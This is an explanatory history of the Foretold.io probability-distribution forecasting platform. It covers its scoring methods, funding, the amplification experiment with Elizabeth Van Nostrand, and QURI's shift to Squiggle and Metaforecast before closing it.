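# The Foretold.io forecasting platform and why QURI closed it

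## What Foretold was and how it worked

Foretold.io was an open-source website where groups of people forecast uncertain quantities as full probability distributions instead of single numbers. Ozzie Gooen, a programmer and forecasting researcher, built it and opened it in October 2019 to two overlapping communities, effective altruism (a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good) and LessWrong (a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence). Gooen set the site aside around 2020 and 2021 in favour of other tools, but it did not formally end until June 2026, when the announcement *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* listed it among the projects to wind down.

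Foretold grew out of Guesstimate, a spreadsheet for calculating with uncertain quantities that Gooen made in 2016. A user who does not know a cost exactly can type a range, and the spreadsheet includes that uncertainty in its calculations. In 2018 Gooen joined the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research centre that studied large risks to humanity, and began research on forecasting. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, or QURI, started in 2019. According to QURI's published timeline, its purpose was to support Gooen's projects and those of Parallel Forecast, a venture that Ben Goldhaber and Jacob Lagerros had started in 2018. QURI gained nonprofit status in 2020, and Gooen left Oxford that year to work on it full-time. So he wrote the first public version of Foretold before QURI was much of an organisation, and at the launch he still described a supporting nonprofit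 as a future plan.

### From question to answer

Gooen (2019), in *Introducing Foretold.io*, described the site as a general-purpose "prediction registry", meaning software for posting questions, recording forecasts, resolving the questions and scoring the forecasters.

Suppose a charity wants to know how many weeks it will take to hire someone. A staff member opens a *community*, Foretold's name for a group of questions with its own members and access settings, and posts the question there. A colleague answers by typing "5 to 20". Foretold's input box was a modified copy of Guesstimate's and accepted the same shorthand.

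Here, "5 to 20" means a lognormal distribution with a 5% chance of an answer below 5 and a 5% chance of one above 20. A lognormal distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. It never goes below zero and has a longer tail on the high side, which suits durations and costs. The median is 10, the midpoint in ratio terms, because 10 is twice 5 and half of 20. The long tail makes the mean a little higher. The standard deviation on the logarithmic scale is ln(20/5) divided by 2 × 1.645, or about 0.42, so the mean is 10 × exp(0.42²/2), or about 10.9 weeks.

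Foretold then stored the forecast as a *cumulative distribution function*, which gives the probability that the answer will be at or below each value. For this forecast, the function equals 0.05 at 5 weeks, 0.5 at 10 and 0.95 at 20. Foretold represented it as two lists, one of values and one of probabilities, as in *Prediction Analysis Tests* (2019), a notebook of trial runs for the site's scoring code. The format is crude, but it can hold a curve of nearly any shape. A forecaster who thought the charity would either hire an internal candidate within a month or search for half a year could submit a forecast with two humps, which a form asking for a best guess and a margin of error would not allow.

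A second colleague, who has run many such searches, types "8 to 12.5". The median is again 10, but the curve is about a third as wide on the logarithmic scale. Foretold combined the forecasts into an aggregate. In *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, the December 2019 write-up of an experiment on the site, the aggregate was the average of everyone's final forecasts. The first colleague gives a 5% chance to a search of more than 20 weeks and the second gives it almost no chance, so the average is about 2.5%. A bot calculated the average. *Bug with Prediction Analysis?* (2019), a notebook that loads a real question from the site, reads the bot's entry from the same list as an ordinary forecaster's. Everyone with access to a community could see both the aggregate and the individual forecasts.

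When the search ended, somebody either cancelled the question or entered the *resolution*, the answer against which Foretold scored the forecasts. The resolution could be a number or another distribution. Distributions were useful for questions that nobody could settle outright. In the December write-up's experiment on claims from the history book *The Unbound Prometheus*, a trusted researcher's uncertain judgement served as the answer.

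### Scoring a distribution

Foretold scored forecasts with versions of the *log score*. For a numerical answer, this is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the true value, where density is the height of the forecast's curve at that point. Higher scores are better. As a rough guide in the December write-up, −0.5 is like giving 70% to an event that then happens, and −4 is like giving it about 5%. Both conversions fit base-2 logarithms, in which a forecast gains one point each time its density at the true value doubles. On that scale, the two colleagues and their average would score as follows.

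| Length of the search | "5 to 20" | "8 to 12.5" | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | −3.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| 12 weeks | −3.8 | −3.3 | −3.5 |
| 16 weeks | −5.0 | −11.1 | −6.0 |

If the search takes 10 weeks, the narrow forecast scores 1.6 points higher than the wide one, because it put about three times as much density there. If it takes 16, the narrow forecast scores about 6 points lower, because it put about a seventieth as much density there. The two score the same at about 8.1 and 12.4 weeks, so the second colleague does better roughly when the answer falls inside the range they entered.

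The Alignment Forum's *Scoring Rules* explains that the log score is *strictly proper*, which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they actually believe. Submitting a narrower range than they believe therefore lowers their expected score. In the example, someone who believes "5 to 20" but submits "8 to 12.5" loses 4.6 points on average, while someone who believes the narrow range but submits the wide one loses only about 1.

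Foretold could also score a forecaster relative to the crowd. Its scoring package, the *Prediction Analysis Library*, needed a prediction and a resolution for every score, and some scores also needed a "market" prediction, meaning the aggregate. In one trial run, a forecaster gave an event a 37.5% chance, the aggregate was 27.5%, and the event did not happen. The forecast alone scored −0.68 on the base-2 log score. Subtracting the aggregate's score left −0.21, a mild penalty for being further from the outcome than the crowd was. This method suits a site where everyone can see the aggregate, because anyone who merely copies it gets zero. The library also averaged a person's scores over time, so a good forecast made early could count for more than the same forecast made on the last day.

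The relative score made colleagues compete with each other, and *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* lists "overly competitive scoring rules" among the problems its organisers still wanted to solve. The score was also hard to interpret. *Bug with Prediction Analysis?* applies it to a real question and has the comment "Why is this positive?" beside the result. A forecaster who beats the aggregate should get a positive score, so there may have been no bug.

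Scores were even more confusing when the resolution was itself a distribution. In the December write-up, a perfect score is 0, but in the table above, a forecast that was narrow and lucky enough could score above 0. A maximum of 0 makes sense if the score measures how far the forecast's curve is from the resolution's curve. The code probably did this, though the write-up specifies only "a version of the logarithmic scoring rule".

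Proper scoring rules also protect less than their name suggests once money is involved. If good scores earn cash and bad ones cost nothing, an open site pays people to sign up and guess. Forecasters may also care about their reputations, or decide that the extra pay for a careful answer isn't worth the hours. The organisers of the 2019 experiment paid a base fee plus a performance bonus, which works when they can choose the participants, but an open site with large prizes would have needed more than that.

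### Private groups and bots

Communities on Foretold could be public or private, and a question's creator could move it from one to another. Private communities addressed a complaint that Gooen had heard in person. He reported that several effective altruist organisations were already forecasting internally, almost all with home-made arrangements in Google Docs. Google Docs does not score forecasters, and the public forecasting sites that do would reveal an organisation's private expectations. Gooen thought that easy support for private groups was one of the main things missing.

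His second addition was a programming interface that let other software use the site. It was built on GraphQL, a query language in which a program specifies exactly which data it wants. Users could create bots, which Foretold scored separately from their owners, so a statistical model could compete with people on the same questions. Gooen hoped that people would eventually use the interface to create and resolve questions automatically, set up experiments and build dashboards. At least one outside organisation wrote software for it. *Source code for ergo.platforms.foretold* is part of a Python library by Ought, a nonprofit that tried to put ideas from AI alignment research to practical use. With it, a researcher could fetch up to 500 questions at a time, read the latest aggregate for each, and submit a forecast with a bot's access token. The library turned random samples from the researcher's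 model into a cumulative curve, of 20 points by default and 1,000 at most. The code shows that the interface worked well enough to build on, but not how much anyone used it.

Foretold later added "notebooks", which its code repository describes as pages that mixed text with tables of forecasts. They suited questions that could be arranged in rows and columns, such as the same quantity for ten countries.

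Early use was modest. At the launch, Gooen listed personal questions, internal predictions at the Future of Humanity Institute, a tournament on the results of the upcoming effective altruism survey, and a few small experiments. He said he was optimising the site for projects with 2 to 100 forecasters. It suited solitary users less well, because people recording private predictions want to write questions quickly, while groups need carefully worded questions that stay fixed.

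### Why not Metaculus?

Metaculus, an established site, already did much of this, and by early 2019 it had about 10,000 registered users and more than 1,000 questions. When readers of the launch post asked how Foretold differed, Gooen answered that he believed Metaculus did not offer distributions of any shape, communities or Foretold's interface for bots. He also described a difference in philosophy. He saw Metaculus as one optimised workflow for one large list of questions, while Foretold was for experimenting with methods of forecasting, "more exploration instead of exploitation". He acknowledged that a site divided into many small communities is bad at directing forecasters to one central set of valuable questions. He also noted that Metaculus hid individual predictions, which could be better or worse depending on what a group wanted.

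When asked why he didn't join Metaculus or a similar site and add the features there, Gooen replied that it is very hard to join a group and get it to change its priorities dramatically, and that his plans were ambitious. That is a fair reason for someone who wants to experiment, but the two sites differed less than the comparison suggests. Metaculus's funding application of early 2019 listed private groups as a planned feature, and its staff were already helping Goldhaber, one of Gooen's closest collaborators, set up a private Metaculus site for questions about AI. A group that wanted privacy could therefore get it from Metaculus, but had to arrange it with Metaculus rather than set it up on the site itself.

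### The money

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants within effective altruism for work that might affect the distant future, funded both projects. By October 2019 Foretold had raised $90,000 from the fund and spent around $25,000, mostly on programming and design. The $90,000 matches the sum of two grants. The fund's *November 2018* (2018) report lists $20,000 to Gooen for the basic setup and initial testing of an "online forecasting community". Its sample questions included how many Google searches there would be for "reinforcement learning" in 2020. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) report adds $70,000, which Gooen had requested to hire a software engineer. In that application he wrote that members of multiple organisations wanted to use Foretold once it had certain features, and that handling more than 1,000 active questions at a time would need a new interface and a reworked back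 end.

Metaculus received $70,000 in the same round, out of the $150,000 it had requested. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who explained both grants, had nearly opposite worries about them. Metaculus had users but nobody working on it full-time, and he thought such projects went a lot better with one dedicated champion. Foretold had a champion, but Habryka doubted whether it would attract users. PredictionBook, an earlier forecasting site, had struggled to do so. Guesstimate, which he considered innovative and very well made, had stalled because few people used it and the businesses that might have paid for it showed little interest. He recommended the Foretold grant anyway because he saw better online tools for collective thinking as a neglected opportunity and trusted Gooen's judgement in the area. He also expected many failures on the way to good platforms, and thought others could build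 on what Gooen wrote about Foretold even if it found no users.

A year later the Long-Term Future Fund gave Metaculus another $65,000. The fund's *April 2020* (2020) report lists no grant to Gooen, which may mean only that he did not ask, since in October he still had most of his earlier funding. Metaculus now had a full-time champion, Tamay Besiroglu, and Habryka had become much more enthusiastic about it. He singled out the ability to enter probability distributions as one of its advantages over the rival Good Judgment Project. Six months earlier, Gooen had put distribution forecasts first on his list of features that set Foretold apart, although Metaculus's distributions may well have been less flexible than Foretold's.

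## The experiments run on Foretold and what they found

The best-documented use of Foretold is an experiment from the autumn of 2019 in which forecasters predicted the conclusions of one independent researcher, Elizabeth Van Nostrand. She writes a blog series in which she checks a sample of a book's claims to decide whether to trust the rest. The checks take hours, which limits how many she can do. In *Epistemic Spot Check* (2019), her post on David Landes's *The Unbound Prometheus*, she explained that if a crowd became good at predicting her verdicts, its predictions could partly replace her investigations. She set out to test this with Foretold and Parallel Forecast, Goldhaber and Lagerros's venture.

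The organisers called the method *amplification*. Many forecasters predict what a trusted *evaluator* will conclude, and the evaluator then investigates only some of the questions.

Two small trial rounds came first, both on books about the fall of Rome. After the second, Van Nostrand reported in *Epistemic Spot Checks* (2019) that the predictions "haven't been very accurate". The trials did show how much question wording matters. One question in the August round was whether the disease burden in Roman cities was "very high". Van Nostrand expected to settle it in two minutes but could get no further than a range of 60% to 90%, partly because the question did not define where "high" ends and "very high" begins. Another of her questions nearly reversed a claim in *The Fate of Rome*, which attributes Rome's population growth to high fertility and not to falling mortality. She noticed only when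 writing up the round in *Epistemic Spot Check* (2019). Even a perfect prediction of her answer to that question would have told readers little about the book.

### The main round

For the third round, Van Nostrand picked ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of the Industrial Revolution, and added a question about the reliability of the whole book. One claim was that pre-industrial Britain had laws more favourable to industry than those of continental Europe. She rated each claim's importance from 1 to 10 and spent three minutes on a first estimate, her "prior".

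She answered with distributions even when a claim was either true or false. In the second Rome round, for example, she answered "64 to 93" when asked how likely it was that cheap mass-produced goods had disappeared from Britain by 600 AD. She meant that ten hours of research would probably leave her between 64% and 93% confident. Forecasters in the main round had to predict the distribution she would enter after about 45 minutes of work on each claim.

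Forecasting ran from 16 to 27 October, with prizes of up to $65 per question. Van Nostrand then drew eight of the ten claims at random and spent six hours on them. Before she started, the organisers gave her a digest of the forecasters' comments that kept the sources and arguments but left out probabilities and overall verdicts. For example, it kept one forecaster's point that the Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had curbed arbitrary power and strengthened merchants, but not his or her conclusion that the claim about British law was more likely true than not. Once she had reached her own answers, Van Nostrand could read everything and revise them, but she changed none.

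### Why a few checks can cover many questions

The forecasters did not know which claims Van Nostrand would draw, so they had a reason to work on all of them. This holds even when the list is far longer than an evaluator could get through. If it had contained 100 claims and she had still checked eight, the chance that work on a given claim would earn a bonus would have fallen from 80% to 8%. To keep the incentive the same, the organisers would have had to raise the top prize from $65 to $650 and spend about ten times as much on prizes overall, but Van Nostrand would still have worked for six hours. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, the companion to the detailed December write-up, describes this as shifting the bottleneck from a few researchers to prize money and competent forecasters. The method is therefore most useful when good evaluators are harder to find than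 money.

The organisers took the idea from Iterated Amplification, a proposal by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge. A person works through a question slowly with help from copies of the current AI system, and together they reach a better answer than either would alone. A new version of the system then learns to predict such answers quickly and becomes the assistant for harder questions. The slow process takes too much effort to use on every question, so it covers only a sample. The system still has to do well on all of them because any could be in the sample.

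On Foretold, Van Nostrand played the role of the slow process, and the forecasters played the role of the system in training. The experiment tested only one step of Christiano's scheme, quickly predicting a slow judge's judgments. Van Nostrand did not go on to use the practised crowd to tackle harder questions, although the digest of comments gave her a little help of that kind.

### The scores

The organisers recruited 19 forecasters through a mailing list of people they knew from effective altruism events and other forecasting sites. Some were highly skilled, while others had little experience but were good with numbers. The organisers then repeated the round with workers from Positly, an online platform that supplies people for surveys and other small tasks.

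The aggregate of the 19 community forecasters had an average log score of about −0.5. The crowdworkers' aggregate scored about −4, as did Van Nostrand's three-minute priors. The scores use base-2 logs, so the gap is roughly equivalent to the community aggregate giving 11 times as much probability to the actual outcomes.

A score of −4 is probably worse than someone who knew nothing would have got by spreading their probability evenly from 0% to 100%. If Foretold scored the distance between a forecast's curve and Van Nostrand's, as it probably did, that even spread would have scored about −1.5 against an answer like "64 to 93". It would have scored as low as −4 only if her answers typically covered about five percentage points, which seems unlikely because she wrote that she had stopped work on several claims while still very uncertain. The priors and the crowdworkers' forecasts must often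 have put too much probability on the wrong values. The organisers noted that averaging forecasts with a uniform distribution would have improved them.

This makes the community forecasters' result less dramatic. They beat the priors by 3.5 points but may have beaten a flat line by only about one point, which is still a real gain.

### Was it worth the cost?

To judge cost-effectiveness, the organisers compared the forecasters with Van Nostrand on information and cost. They treated the mean of her final distribution as the true answer, then calculated how much better her final distribution and the crowd's aggregate each scored than her prior, giving more weight to important claims. To estimate cost, they surveyed participants about the time they spent and what it was worth.

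By this calculation, the community forecasters cost 120% as much as asking Van Nostrand would have and returned 72% as much information per unit spent, so they supplied about 86% as much information as she would have (1.20 × 0.72). The average scores give almost the same result, since the rise from −4 for the priors to −0.5 covers 88% of the distance to a perfect score of 0.

So anyone who could get Van Nostrand to do the work should have asked her. Amplification would be worthwhile only if she had no time or if the forecasts became cheaper. The cost might well have fallen, because most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each question. The organisers suggested that the first person to answer was often one of the best, or that later forecasters had stayed too close to the aggregate they could see. They also thought that averaging two or three curves might already have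 added most of the uncertainty needed. If so, mixing a flat curve into Van Nostrand's prior would have produced some of the gain without any forecasters.

The cost figure is also uncertain. In comments under *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, an organiser explained that the cost model used an average of 30 minutes per forecaster per claim. Van Nostrand averaged 45. If everyone's time were worth the same, 120% of her cost would pay for fewer than two forecasters per claim, so either very few people answered each question or the organisers valued forecasters' time well below hers. The organisers also left out their own time, including time spent designing the round and filtering the comments.

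The crowdworkers' return was negative. Relying on their aggregate would have been worse than relying on Van Nostrand's prior, a three-minute guess that gave more probability to the mean of her final answer.

### How much the results can bear

The experiment used a small sample of eight claims from one book, judged by one person. The organisers published a graph with a band of one standard error around each group's average score. When they plotted 95% intervals instead, the two groups' intervals overlapped for 80% to 90% of the experiment. This overlap is weaker evidence against a difference than it seems, because both groups answered the same questions and the community forecasters scored higher on every one. If the groups had been equally good, the chance of either group scoring higher on all eight would have been less than 1%.

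The comparison cannot show why the community forecasters did better, because the two groups differed in skill, information and pay. The organisers added the crowdworkers only after seeing the first results, and gave them a simplified version of the task. The crowdworkers did not know that Van Nostrand would be the judge, so they could not read her earlier posts to learn how she thinks. They also put in less effort, and were paid about $15 an hour, with a $35 bonus for the top three.

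The digest of comments is a more serious problem, because it let forecasters influence the judgement they were predicting. A forecaster who predicts a high probability because of the Glorious Revolution, and then cites it in a comment to the judge, may score better without being any closer to the truth. The organisers acknowledged the risk of a "self-fulfilling prophecy" and considered repeating the experiment on questions with known answers, without showing the judge any comments. Even without the digest, a high score would show agreement with Van Nostrand rather than accuracy about the Industrial Revolution, and forecasters from similar circles may share her blind spots.

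The organisers checked whether her judgements were stable. She spent three more hours on each of two randomly drawn claims, and a week later she reread her notes on the others and answered again. *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes her as "highly consistent and reliable". But Van Nostrand wrote that the two drawn questions were the ones that benefited least from extra time, because they were narrow and factual, with limited material to read. Nobody tested whether three more hours would have changed her mind on the more interpretive claims.

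The organisers answered most of these criticisms by saying that they had run an exploration, not a rigorous experiment. They wanted to try many ideas quickly, made decisions as they went, disclosed which ones they had made afterwards, and published the data. They claimed only a tentative "existence proof" that forecasters can amplify a researcher's work. The results roughly support that claim, provided that the comments don't account for most of the results.

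It is less clear whether the method scales. One reader pointed out that if the forecasters are themselves generalist researchers who spend about as long on a question as the evaluator, it isn't obvious what has been gained. An organiser replied that the cost of people's time matters more than the minutes spent, and that it was useful to learn that others could do Van Nostrand's work at all. That reply depends on capable forecasters being easier to find than trusted evaluators. The crowdworkers' scores suggest that capable forecasters may be in limited supply, though the comparison was flawed.

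### Practical obstacles

Taking part was complicated because forecasters had to understand the scoring rule, the input format, the random draw and the idea that the right answer was a distribution. Foretold could not export graphs, so Van Nostrand relied on screenshots. It let her combine several curves into one, which she found great for hedging but bad for making her answers clear.

Expressing a belief as a curve was hard even for people who knew the subject. The organisers proposed having some participants do the research and others turn it into numbers. They wanted to give Van Nostrand a "distribution buddy" who would interview her and work out which curve matched her views. But the relative scoring rule discouraged this kind of cooperation. A forecaster who posted a useful comment helped everyone else, which improved the aggregate forecast and lowered the forecaster's own bonus. Several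 people wrote detailed comments anyway, perhaps because they knew Van Nostrand would see them, but they did not discuss the questions with one another.

Writing the questions also took a lot of work. A large crowd needs everything spelled out because it lacks the shared context of a small team that forecasts its own questions. The most important questions may also be the hardest to delegate to a crowd. The organisers gave the example of a venture capitalist who asks a crowd to predict which start-ups the investor will fund. The crowd always predicts "no investment" and is right 99 times out of 100, but the one company it misses is worth more than all the rest. Better software could have made Foretold easier to learn but would not have solved that problem.

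### Other uses of the site

Nuño Sempere, who had done paid work for Gooen, used Foretold to test whether forecasters could identify which small projects were worth doing. He published the experiment in November 2020. Ten people predicted how many upvotes the results of 20 possible projects would receive on online forums. He also changed the scoring. Half of a forecaster's score came from the information they added and half from what the other forecasters added, so helping others now raised their own score.

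Sempere carried out eight of the projects and published five, which got between 20 and 49 upvotes. The forecasters could somewhat tell the more popular projects from the less popular ones but were generally too optimistic. The best-scoring set of forecasts was one Sempere had made himself, under a bot account, from the point of view of a cynic. One participant entered high numbers for the projects they wanted Sempere to do. Sempere considered the experiment badly underpowered and came to think that upvotes were a poor measure of value.

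Little is known about the other experiments. When he launched the site, Gooen mentioned the tournament on the effective altruism survey and the Future of Humanity Institute's internal forecasts, but neither seems to have led to published results, so it is hard to tell how well private communities worked for the organisations they were meant for. In December 2019 Goldhaber posted plots from a "Wikipedia Experiment", which may have used Foretold. In March and April 2020 Gooen made several notebooks to generate tables of Foretold variables, including one for continents and rates and one for Ought. The dates fit a collaboration with Epidemic Forecasting, a group that worked on predicting the spread of COVID-19, but the titles do not mention it and there seems to be no public account of any results.

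The record on AI questions is thinner still. The clearest example is the sample question about Google searches for "reinforcement learning" from Gooen's 2018 grant, and it is not clear that anyone ever forecast it on the site. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* mentions that some of the people behind the amplification experiment had also set up the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a panel of AI researchers who would judge questions that facts alone could not settle. For example, a forecaster in 2000 might have predicted that by 2020 a program could become superhuman at the board game Othello purely by playing against itself. The technology of 2020 could very plausibly do it, but if nobody had built the program, a strict reading would count the forecast as wrong. The council could instead judge what would have happened if someone had tried.

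Parallel Forecast ran the council and offered its services to any forecasting project, but no published account seems to connect its verdicts to questions on Foretold. The larger AI forecasting efforts used other platforms. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, commissioned a set of forecasts on AI progress from Metaculus and ran the same questions on Hypermind, another forecasting site, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023).

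## Why work moved to Squiggle and Metaforecast

Gooen seems never to have announced that he had stopped developing Foretold, so the best evidence of when he stopped is his move to Squiggle, a small programming language for writing probability distributions. Meanwhile, QURI also built Metaforecast, a search tool for forecasts on other sites.

In April 2020 Gooen was still making notebooks to generate Foretold questions. On 16 August he gave a short talk about a new language, which he then called Squiggly. He published a fuller introduction, *Squiggle*, on 24 November, according to LessWrong's *QURI* page. In it he said he split his time between the language, writing, and running QURI. He did not mention work on Foretold, so development had probably stopped or nearly stopped by then.

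The Foretold site stayed online, and Metaforecast still collected forecasts from selected Foretold communities when QURI launched it in March 2021. QURI opened Squiggle to the public as an "early access" version in August 2022. The usual date for the end of work on Foretold, around 2021, is therefore an inference, and the evidence fits late 2020 slightly better. A November 2024 copy of Foretold's code page does not settle the date, because it has no notice that work had ended and still describes the 2019 tournament on the effective altruism survey as open.

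### From an input box to a language

Squiggle grew out of the box where Foretold's users typed forecasts such as "5 to 20". When Gooen began Foretold in 2018, he hoped to reuse Guesstimate's input box unchanged. But Guesstimate drew random samples and plotted them as a histogram, which is good enough for a rough budget but bad for scoring. The log score depends on the height of the curve at one exact point, and a histogram's height depends partly on which samples the computer draws, so two people who typed the same forecast could get different scores.

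The problem was worst in the tails. If the computer draws 1,000 samples from "5 to 20", about 50 will be above 20 and only about five above 30. Gooen tried smoothing the samples into a curve but could not get this to work well.

He and a few helpers then wrote an editor that calculated curves directly. It could mix two standard curves, but it broke if the user then multiplied the mixture by 100. In those cases Foretold fell back on the old sampling editor, which had a slightly different syntax, so users had to keep track of two syntaxes. To choose the right method for each part of a formula, the software needed its own interpreter, a program that reads typed instructions and carries them out. Sebastian Kosch, a programmer who helped on the project, wrote the first version.

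Once the developers had an interpreter, adding variables and functions took little extra work. Gooen estimated that 90% of the effort behind Squiggle had gone into the distribution editor and 10% into the functions that made it a language. Much of the work on Foretold's input box thus carried over to Squiggle.

These three lines use the 2020 syntax:

```
5 to 10
mm(normal(5,2), uniform(14,19), [.2,.8])
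myFunction(t) = normal(t,10)
```

The first line returns a lognormal distribution, as the same shorthand did on Foretold. The `mm` line returns a mixture, with a 20% chance that the value comes from a bell curve centred on 5 and an 80% chance that it falls between 14 and 19. The last line defines a function that returns a different distribution for each value of `t`. If `t` is 3, the result is a bell curve centred on 3 with a standard deviation of 10.

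Gooen hoped people would one day use Squiggle to submit complex predictions "on Foretold and other platforms", and he did not present it as a replacement for Foretold.

### Functions instead of separate forecasts

In the August talk, Gooen said, "The future is functions, not distributions." In the November post he gave the example of a function that predicts the market value of any company at any time until 2050. On an ordinary forecasting site, predicting the values of ten companies in each of the next 30 years would take 300 questions. Foretold's tables could organize those questions, but somebody still had to fill in 300 cells. A forecaster who could submit a function of company and year could cover all 300 predictions with that one function.

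The function can be simple. Gooen suggested modelling Tesla's share price as growing by between −3% and 8% a year. If the price is $100 today and the same uncertain growth rate applies every year, the 90% range is $97 to $108 after one year, $74 to $216 after ten, and about $40 to $1,006 after 30. This one assumption gives a distribution for every year, and the distributions widen with time, as they should.

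Functions also make forecasts easier to combine and reuse. If two people submit functions with the same inputs, software can average them for any year, including years nobody had asked about. Gooen contrasted this with the COVID-19 models of 2020. Visitors to a public dashboard could choose a country and see a projection, but outsiders found it very difficult to write software that used the underlying model. He had a similar complaint about Guesstimate. A person could model their own risk of injury from cycling, but others could adapt the model only by editing it by hand.

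A function of company and year still gives 300 separate distributions without showing how the values move together. Suppose ten companies' values each have a standard deviation of $20 billion. Their total has a standard deviation of about $63 billion if the values vary independently, but $200 billion if they all rise and fall together. Squiggle treated distributions as independent when it combined them by sampling. A reader of *Squiggle* suggested a standard statistical method for handling dependence, and Gooen replied that he had looked into it a little but wasn't sure how practical it was.

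### Metaforecast

Metaforecast took less work because nobody had to make forecasts for it. Nuño Sempere, who had run the experiment on small projects, led Metaforecast, and its first version took a few weeks.

Once a day, Metaforecast fetched current forecasts from more than ten platforms, through their programming interfaces or by reading their web pages, and put them into a common format. A user could then search for a word such as "Germany" and see matching questions from all the platforms, with the probability for each.

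Each result also had a rating of one to five stars, because a probability from three casual users deserves less trust than one from hundreds of practised forecasters. The rating depended on the platform, the number of forecasts and, for some prediction markets, how much money was available for trading. A Metaculus question got two stars if it had fewer than 100 forecasts and four if it had more than 300. Questions from Good Judgment's professional "superforecasters" got four stars, and those from Foretold got two. People who knew the platforms chose these ratings by judgement. QURI hoped to base later ratings on each platform's record of accuracy.

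At launch, Metaforecast tracked about 2,100 active questions, about 55% of them on Metaculus. It also indexed 17,000 public Guesstimate models and gave each a one-star rating because many were not really forecasts.

Metaforecast partly solved the problem of scattered forecasts. Foretold could bring forecasts together only if people moved to it, while Metaforecast could use forecasts already made on other platforms. But it did not merge similar questions, so if two platforms had differently worded questions about the same election, users had to work out whether the probabilities were comparable. The first version also could not display forecasts of numbers or dates, so it left out the distributions that Foretold had been built to collect.

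Sempere and the programmer Vyacheslav Matyuhin later added charts, dashboards and an interface that let other software use the data to Metaforecast. By then Sempere was working on it mostly in his spare time, and development had slowed. QURI eventually closed Metaforecast along with Foretold.

### Possible reasons for the move

Gooen does not seem to have explained why he stopped working on Foretold, though he did explain why he wanted to work on Squiggle. The reasons for leaving Foretold are mostly inferred from what he wrote about the newer projects.

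The safest inference is that Gooen lacked the time to develop both Foretold and Squiggle. In November 2020 he said he was Squiggle's only active developer, and he was also running QURI. Foretold needed someone to maintain its accounts, private communities, scoring and bots. Gooen guessed that ambitious versions of Squiggle would take anywhere from 50 to more than 5,000 years of engineering work.

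A sudden shortage of money is a less likely explanation. QURI received a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2020, and Gooen wrote in the November post that QURI had some funding and that he was interested in hiring. QURI may not have had enough money for two large software projects, but it had enough for Gooen to choose which one to pursue.

Gooen also called writing functions for forecasts "highly neglected" and was surprised that so few people had explored it. By contrast, QURI's launch post for Metaforecast described a "proliferation of forecasting platforms". This suggests he thought a new format would add more than further work on one platform among many. But the neglect may have had good reasons. His guesses about why nobody had built such a language included that it was too technical for many people, that it would be slow to make money, and that the work was harder than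 he realised.

The number of forecasters on rival platforms probably mattered too, though Gooen does not seem to have given it as a reason. In the August talk he called Metaculus "about the best forecasting platform we have right now". He planned first to let people on Metaculus and similar sites submit functions written in Squiggle, which would have given him access to an existing crowd. But this depended on those platforms agreeing to support the format, much the same difficulty that had put him off joining an existing site in 2019.

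Gooen was open to switching projects even before Foretold launched. In a recorded conversation in 2019, he said that if another project suited him better and had a higher expected value, he would do that instead, and he gave a programming tool as an example. He was committed to improving how people estimate and forecast, and Foretold was one way to do it.

### Was software the problem?

Vaniver, a LessWrong writer and the other person in that conversation, doubted that better software would make much difference. Vaniver argued that prediction markets were already fairly easy to run, and that organisations that might benefit from them weren't held back by a lack of programmers. The Good Judgment Project had succeeded mainly by running a tournament and selecting the best forecasters, and its software was a small part of the work.

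Vaniver also doubted that more forecasts would lead to better decisions. The LessWrong team could predict how many posts the site would have, but they could not judge from that number whether the site was any good. An executive who hears that an event has an 87% chance of happening may not know how to use the figure. Vaniver expected that if forecasting were easy to make useful, crude early tools would already have succeeded.

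Gooen replied that the early tools were too crude to be a fair test. He estimated that PredictionBook had taken one or two years of engineering work and Metaculus three to five. An audience member pointed out that four friends who wanted to record their distributions for a question still couldn't set up a private channel in five minutes. Gooen added that commercial software for private groups cost around $400 a month.

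This made Vaniver somewhat more optimistic about forecasting tools for effective altruists, who were unusually interested in numbers and had money to spend on decisions, but not about selling the tools to ordinary companies. Gooen said he would be more inclined to give up if one or two excellent programming teams had tried similar ideas creatively and failed.

Ought later stopped developing Ergo, the Python library that let researchers send forecasts to Foretold. One of the developers explained that for many questions, the bottleneck was "the high-quality research and reasoning" behind good forecasts rather than forecasting infrastructure, so Ought decided to work on research and reasoning instead. The developer still thought projects like Ergo and Squiggle were valuable, and offered to advise a successor if it had at least five regular users.

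The amplification experiment's organisers had trouble finding forecasters and wording questions, which gives Vaniver and Ought's objection some support. But the objection does not explain why Gooen moved to Squiggle, because Squiggle is infrastructure too. Squiggle also takes more work to use than Foretold did, since forecasters have to write a small program as well as form a view. Its main practical advantage is that it is useful to one person working alone, such as a researcher estimating the value of a grant, while a forecasting platform is of limited use without other forecasters.

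### What happened to the plan for functions

By the 2022 release, that kind of individual estimation had become Squiggle's main use. QURI used the language for its own estimates, and the Future Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism, had begun trying it out to estimate the value of grants. QURI still described Squiggle as a way to write functions as forecasts, but it listed integration with forecasting platforms as future work. In the announcement, it invited interested platforms to get in touch.

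Gooen returned to the idea in 2024 (around May, according to the EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute* page) with a proposal for "scorable functions". A tournament would specify what information a function receives and what it must predict. For example, a function might receive an interest rate, an unemployment rate and a month, and return a distribution for inflation. Forecasters would submit code, and the platform would store it, run it whenever someone wanted a forecast, and score the results as the real figures came in.

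Scorable functions could help even with yes-or-no questions. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance of happening this year, but thinks the chance should fall steadily to 10% by December if it still hasn't happened. On an ordinary site, the forecaster has to keep updating the number or write a bot to do it. With a scorable function, they could submit the whole path in January, and everyone else could see it.

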